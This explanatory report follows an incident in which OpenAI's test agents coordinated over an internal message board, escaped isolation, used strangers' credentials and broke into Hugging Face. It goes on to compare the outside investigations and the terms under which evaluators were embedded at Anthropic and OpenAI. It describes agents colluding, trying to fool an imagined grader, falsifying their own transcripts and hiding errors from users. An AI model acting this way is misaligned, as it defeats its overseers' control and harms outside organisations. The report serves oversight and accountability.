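OpenAI's published documents contain few forecasts that a reader could check. In 2023 Mądry named models acting autonomously as one of the dangers OpenAI would study, and the 2025 Preparedness Framework listed models that undermine their safeguards among the dangers the company could not yet measure well. OpenAI therefore anticipated the right kind of danger, but it did not estimate how likely agents were to escape from a test or specify what would show that containment was failing, so the intrusion does not strictly refute any forecast OpenAI made.

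OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026), published afterwards, gives the clearest account of what the company was relying on. Each run was supposed to stay in its own isolated environment, with separate controls on what it could reach over the network. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from helping with hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, so the isolation had to hold without those filters.

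On 5 July, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They repaired it, and on 7 July the company restarted its hacking tests. Restarting made sense only if OpenAI expected the repairs to hold, so it was also a prediction. The earliest run in the outside investigators' records began at about 21:00 UTC that evening. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet at 00:06, about three hours later.

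| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training leave each other notes on an internal service, and some reach the internet | One OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents using the service as a message board | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Agents' activity crashes the service, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI's security responders |
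| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public, now including the missed alerts |

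OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": unsolvable tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them off course. Its own timeline makes "unexpected" hard to accept, because all these factors had appeared more than six weeks before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to break out of its environment. Within a week agents were asking each other for help through the message board, and one had used someone else's exposed login to search Hugging Face for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet.

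OpenAI pieced much of this together later by searching millions of past runs, once it knew what to look for. But some of its staff had seen enough in time to act. On 27 June, responders found the message board and linked it to the test, yet a week later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's monitoring worked reasonably well here, but it struggled to get observations to someone with the authority, and the inclination, to stop the test.

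### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping control of AI systems that may have goals of their own. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

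| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | April to late July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Records | OpenAI's own systems, test runs and training runs | 1.2 million message-board entries, about 1,300 agent transcripts, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Time | About five weeks after the discovery | Six days on site, in three visits |
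| Outside help | CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers | None paid for by OpenAI, apart from free use of its models |
| Control over the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove anything not already public |

The incident was much larger than outsiders had realised. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it could not see how many agents had produced them. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had believed there were one or two. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI's report does not give these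 totals. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators found one agent that refused outright to take part. They found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. A developer therefore can't count on one agent to report another, at least with these models.

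The investigators learned as much as they did partly because they checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which began with about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected. By the second visit the investigators had about 285. To test how complete this set was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the author's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

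OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search instead of by hand. This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. They estimated their final coverage at a little over 90% of activity on the board. They learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have missed this and had little idea how much else they were missing. OpenAI deserves credit for repeating a calculation that reflected badly on its own data, and for acting on the result.

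### Where the two accounts differ

Early reports explained the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that the models had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the benchmark. OpenAI's August report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues reached a different view. By the time of the attack, agents on the board already had a general way to produce correct answers. They thought an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they wanted to know how it worked and how to fool it. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The main motive was the grader for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%.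 An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked it carefully, so the exact split is unreliable. No such grader existed. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI never checked how an agent had obtained its answer, and the agents could have scored full marks by handing in what they had.

A developer would respond differently to each motive. If agents steal answers, the developer can store the answers more securely. That does little good if agents are trying to deceive whatever is judging them, and such deception could appear wherever a model believes another model is checking its work. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in its report that models tried to trick automated graders, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than on whether this happened.

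The two accounts conflict more directly over the records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found falsified output in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, though they could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts it gave the investigators. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about this sentence, and the public can't tell which log OpenAI means.

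The figures for the test itself are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. The benchmark's creators, whom Wijk and colleagues cite, estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or at least 269, are impossible to solve in the intended way. Either that estimate is too high, or models have been credited with solving at least 70 of these tasks some other way. If the second explanation is right, a company using ExploitGym to measure hacking ability would partly be measuring skill at cheating, a problem neither report addresses.

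### What a brief investigation left out

The investigators rightly called their work brief. They had six days to study an incident that OpenAI's own staff were still trying to understand, and they had agreed to answer only seven questions. These covered the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

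The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, whether OpenAI investigated properly and whether its planned fixes would help. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Almost everything known about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI published facts that embarrassed it, which is some reason to believe them, but nobody outside the company could look for facts it left out.

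The same applies to OpenAI's claims about what would have prevented the incident. It says the system it has since installed to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that in preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions used in a commercial product. (One passage names the product as ChatGPT and another as Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.) These claims may well be accurate, but OpenAI tested its new defences against an attack it had already studied, and the next attack will presumably look different.

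Even within their scope, the three investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis because the transcripts were far too long for them to read. They caught it making errors and describing malicious acts too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They still thought no other method could have covered so much material in the time. Having a model from another developer read the transcripts too would at least have been useful.

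OpenAI had wide power to edit the report. The investigators' private version included over 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version, so the rest appear as paraphrases. It also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. As a safeguard, both sides had agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms, and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so, and the investigators stated that it had not.

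The investigators took no payment, but they were candid about another pressure. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next accident. They write that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating the text, though they stand by their conclusions. METR's earlier reviews for Anthropic had the same weakness in a different form, since there the company could veto publication. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to weigh the next invitation against the current report, but might meet less helpful staff. The openness of the nine researchers was a large part of what made these six days productive. (OpenAI later dismissed staff who had worked on its investigation.)

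### If Hugging Face had kept quiet

The public first learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had also gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe.

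OpenAI would probably have discovered its part in the intrusion even if Hugging Face had not disclosed it. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI confirm the connection quickly. Without the disclosure, OpenAI would still have had to tell Hugging Face about the credentials, but it could largely have decided for itself whether to tell anyone else.

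The events of May suggest how such a decision might go. Agents used strangers' logins to create a repository and run a small application on Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this activity was unrelated to the July attack. Hugging Face announced no breach at the time, and OpenAI's account became public only in August. OpenAI also reports that agents used a customer's account to store files on another outside service, which it calls only "Organization 1". It says it found no evidence of wider harm there, but without the service's name, readers don't know whom to ask for a second opinion.

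Early disclosures also need correcting, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records several revisions to the companies' accounts. It argues that such revisions are not a sign of bad reporting if they are dated and explained, which seems right. OpenAI later added, for example, that Astra, its next flagship model, was not involved. According to the technical report, however, a different model from the same family took part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

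Other cases came to light only when developers reported them. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that these tests went back to April, so the public heard about the earliest of them at least three months late. In August OpenAI learned of an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later, depending on the day it found out. Establishing the facts takes time, and a company may reasonably want to avoid a false alarm. But OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection, when the intrusion was already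 public and Hugging Face was looking for the culprit.

These cases suggest that outsiders cannot reliably estimate the number of incidents from the ones they know about. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. METR has proposed that companies systematically log such misbehaviour and have the most serious cases investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what drove the agents and how training produced it. A log would at least let an investigator compare the cases a company announced with those it did not.

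### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI first stopped the test, shutting down active ExploitGym runs from 19 July and blocking new ones by the 20th. By 23 July it had also shut down work on the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning meant for products on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. These pauses were a real sacrifice for a company racing its competitors. But the run started two days after the two reports came out, so outsiders had almost no time to find a flaw in OpenAI's explanation before the company acted on it.

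OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The new containment had failed, which counts against it. However, OpenAI disclosed the failure within five days, compared with about three months for the events of May.

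In September the company went further and proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run begins. Altman acknowledged at the time that earlier frameworks had concentrated on the release of finished models. The July intrusion shows why waiting until release was too late. Nobody planned to release the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's review of one of its training runs found that probing of forbidden infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased as training went on. The model had sometimes earned rewards for such behaviour, which would have reinforced it.

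A safety case for that run would have needed to include the claim that agents could communicate only through the tool OpenAI gave them. The note of 12 May would have refuted that claim. Whether anyone would then have stopped the run depends on what the safety case required. Listing the controls without specifying which observation would end the training would have changed little.

OpenAI has adopted one rule that is specific enough to test. When its monitoring raises a severe alert, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, the decision on 27 June should have been to pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI follows the rule only by comparing the alerts with what staff did next. That requires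 access to internal records of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September to open to embedded evaluators.

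## Outside evaluators working within the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic made their September promises after a smaller experiment in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were then using internally.

### METR's report on four companies

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and whether progress was speeding up. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what confidential information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

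METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents coordinated for days without OpenAI's knowledge, though this was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

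METR assessed whole companies at a fixed time instead of single models before their release, and it tentatively planned to do this again in late 2026. This is a better way to look for dangers that arise inside a company, since a review timed to product launches would have missed the unreleased model mainly responsible for the July intrusion.

METR disclosed a serious weakness in the pilot. A company could withdraw silently at any point until it approved the use of its confidential information, so it could apparently read METR's private report and then leave. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published findings are too favourable.

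METR also made concessions to keep good relations with the companies. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices probably did little harm to its assessment of the industry as a whole. But they make the report much less useful for judging whether one company is more careful than another.

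Even so, METR had more freedom than outside testers used to have. METR has said that nobody should think it "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work on them. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It could not retrain GPT-4 to draw out hidden abilities, and it never had access to the version OpenAI released.

In late 2025, OpenAI still tightly controlled what outside testers could publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with these testers, which required them to get written approval before publishing their work and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical-minded groups published under these terms. But a tester who found an unreleased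 model deceiving its users could not have published the evidence without OpenAI's consent.

### The September pledges and the October negotiations

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies as a first step towards pacing the technology's development. He wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI said soon after that assessors should have "editorial independence".

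Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less independence in private than in public, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

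The companies mainly fear that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own staff observe evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic also points out that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors. These concerns are reasonable, since an evaluator with real access will learn things that competitors would pay a great deal to know.

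However, information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, Anthropic's training methods would interest competitors, and METR's questions about them in 2025 exposed a mistake in the company's safety argument. A rule that protects all information about training would hide such mistakes from the public.

Apollo Research argues that a third party can resolve this conflict by examining the sensitive records and publishing only its conclusion. It also thinks evaluators could pool expertise in detecting scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, and spread the effort across several developers. A ban on working at two companies at once would make that harder. Readers who see only the conclusion must also trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is competent and free to report bad news.

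In September, evaluators issued a public letter of minimum conditions, which more than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

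### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks outside evaluation must meet. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, including when a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company. They need access to its models and to information about how it trained them and how its safeguards work. They must also be free to publish.

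So far only METR has this level of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also have near-employee access. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights.

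OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and intends to assess the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to judge a model's alignment late in training.
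- Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers fix problems.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms, so they are the best ones to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models subvert their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice |
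| Excluded information | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
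| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, with no veto | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified, without revealing the contents | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

The exclusions matter more than the length of the visit. Anthropic has named in advance three kinds of information it will withhold, so METR can tell when the company withholds something else. OpenAI's grounds for withholding are broader, and a company could plausibly describe almost any fact about how it trains a model as intellectual property. Anthropic's exclusion of architecture also leaves a gap, because how a model works internally may affect how far its written reasoning can be trusted. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants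 s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

Apollo's most restrictive term concerns conversations with employees. Apollo cannot publish information based on what an OpenAI employee has told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alert, and no written record survives. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and that this limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

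Checking such statements makes sense because an employee may be mistaken, but OpenAI would be deciding whether to confirm an allegation against itself. Apollo could instead publish an uncorroborated account, label it as such, and print OpenAI's reply beside it. Journalists and accident investigators often handle conflicting testimony this way, which lets readers judge both sides.

In some cases, Anthropic's terms are no stricter on the company than OpenAI's. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, a tighter restriction than any Apollo has announced at OpenAI. Readers who see "independent evaluator" in an Anthropic document therefore have to check which tier the evaluator is in.

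### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's access is limited, but its questions are unusually clear. OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users, as OpenAI reported. Apollo will examine whether four claims about such subversion are true, and will publish one report on the first and another on the rest:

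1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

To check claim 1, Apollo will have access to selected training data, copies of models saved at different stages of training, and records of changes OpenAI made along the way. It could look for cases where a model earned a reward for deceiving its grader. OpenAI has reported that the research model behind the July intrusion sometimes earned rewards for probing forbidden infrastructure. If that counts as subversion, claim 1 is false for that model, so Apollo's verdict may depend on which models OpenAI selects.

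A single clear example of subversion would refute claim 2. Finding no subversion would be harder to interpret, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test, as METR warned in its reviews of Anthropic. Such a result would be more convincing if Apollo stated in advance what it considers a strong evaluation and how much effort it will spend looking for subversion before concluding that there is none.

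Claim 3 is about what has already happened, so the evidence may exist in OpenAI's logs. One attempt would refute the claim, but Apollo can confirm it only by seeing nearly all the relevant records. Apollo could estimate its coverage from a random sample, as the July investigators did.

Claim 4 supports claim 3, because a clean record is weak evidence if the company would not have noticed an attempt. Claim 4 is also the most likely to need splitting up, because it could be true of elaborate sabotage but false of simple concealment, as METR's objection to a similar claim about Claude Opus 4 suggests.

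These are much better questions than whether OpenAI's models are "safe", because an outsider can say which observation would count against each answer, and nobody has to agree first on how much risk is tolerable. The weak point is that OpenAI may redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions before publication, so readers could learn that Apollo considers claim 3 true without learning how many records it examined.

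### Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that people should be glad OpenAI did this at all, voluntarily and with credible partners, but that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in late September, but it did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the Accord but appears to be retreating from the pledge.

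Other critics compare the assessors' access with an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the internal Slack channels where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the July investigators before the company dismissed him, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". He may have a grievance, but he knows better than most people what such investigators need.

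Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Transluce may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.)

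OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff the company has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to the main safety claims.

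That may be a sensible way to run a first phase, but it isn't employee-like access, because an employee can ask a colleague on another team a question without telling management first. Cost and secrecy don't fully explain the difference, since Anthropic has similar secrets and gave the same nonprofit much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI could still keep the pledge by treating these agreements as a first step. It would help if the company said so and gave a date for the next step.

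### What six people can examine

Some security professionals doubted that even Anthropic's arrangement was large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whereas METR's six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell still thought the arrangement was better than none, and suggested judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

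Apollo's six people can do much more than the July investigators had time for. The three July investigators spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days between them. If Apollo's team works full time for four months, it will have about 520 working days, nearly thirty times as many. It also has a narrower subject than METR's team at Anthropic, which can in principle look into anything from a training run to how the company handles an incident.

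A small team can learn a lot from a random sample about common problems, such as how often a model cheats. If six people read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and found no serious misbehaviour, they could say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of transcripts. That result would do little to rule out a rare disaster, because 1% of a million transcripts is still 10,000.

Evaluators looking for rare events therefore need to know where to look, and staff can tell them. For example, an evaluator who spoke to the right responder at OpenAI in late June could have learned of the agents' message board in minutes. This makes OpenAI's restrictions on conversations more damaging than a small team or a short visit, because people who aren't on the approved list may know about problems that nobody thought to put in a report.

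Even a large outside team would depend on the company's own work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. AI companies have an interest in that view, but it seems right here. Evaluators who visit for four months can't watch every training run, and they mostly examine records that company staff chose to keep.

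### Who pays and who can offend

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. This policy rules out the crudest conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on such contracts for income still has a reason to stay on good terms with the client. Financial auditors have the same problem, since the companies they examine also pay them.

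Goodfire is the hardest of the four to describe as an outside check. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Declining that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company fix its models is different from telling the public whether the company's claims about them are true.

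Anthropic requires evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is almost impossible for embedded evaluators. METR's team, for example, uses Anthropic's computers and offices and needs its permission to be there. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

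METR has acknowledged this pressure more than once, and removing a company's veto does not relieve it. Outsiders could not easily detect its effect on a report, since it would appear as a milder adjective or a redaction that the evaluator did not contest.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The comparison fails on the point most important to this dispute, because bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't ask them to leave, whereas METR's six evaluators work for a nonprofit that is at Anthropic by invitation. Companies could reduce the pressure on evaluators by agreeing to long, fixed terms that they couldn't cut short after a critical report or a change of management, or by letting someone else choose the evaluators.

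### Findings published by early December

The most concrete finding came from another pilot at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

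The terms of this pilot were stricter than those of either later arrangement. Each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future. Withholding the details of an unrepaired weakness is easy to defend, since publishing them would show others how to exploit it, but forbidding the evaluators to mention a redaction is harder to justify.

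Outside groups have continued to review Anthropic's risk reports. SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier report, and in October it was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. In late October, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had reached much the same conclusion in its review of the section on automated research.

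None of the four assessors appears to have published findings under OpenAI's November agreements by early December. OpenAI and Apollo gave no starting date for their four-month period. If Apollo began on the day of the announcement, it will finish in mid-March 2027.

### Assessment, verification and legal duties

People use "assessment" for almost any outside look at a model, so it's easy to overrate a short visit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) sets a higher standard. It defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. An evaluator can assess a model by running its own tests and giving an opinion, but to verify a company's claim it needs enough evidence to find out whether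 the claim is false.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest involves a time-limited audit of a particular system. The highest involves continuous verification that would still work if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Nothing Anthropic or OpenAI has announced comes close to the highest level, because in both cases evaluators rely on the company to show them genuine and complete records.

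By this standard, METR's Frontier Risk Report is mostly an assessment, since METR formed its own view of the risk and had to take much of the companies' information on trust. Apollo's work at OpenAI is closer to verification because Apollo starts from definite claims and looks for evidence against them. OpenAI's attestations are an exception, because when OpenAI confirms something an employee told Apollo, the confirmation is another statement from OpenAI that Apollo has not verified.

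The White House Accord does little to settle how far evaluators should go. Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page document in late September. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reported that it does not specify how companies should conduct the reviews. All the arrangements compared here could therefore satisfy the Accord, as could a much weaker one.

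California's SB 53, which penalises large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, also requires them to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Readers can therefore see when a company used no outside evaluators. But the law does not require companies to use them, and it sets no minimum for what evaluators must be allowed to see or publish.

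The state can also obtain evidence through a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in the same week the company announced its four assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may be able to refute that. But if the case goes ahead, the state can ask a court to compel OpenAI to produce documents and its staff to testify, including staff the company would not have chosen for an interview.

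## Two OpenAI release decisions, GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

Outside evaluators can publish what they find, but a company's executives decide whether to release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, even though some of its testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days. In September 2026 it held back a new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. Outsiders know much more about the first decision because OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake.

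### How users' ratings changed GPT-4o

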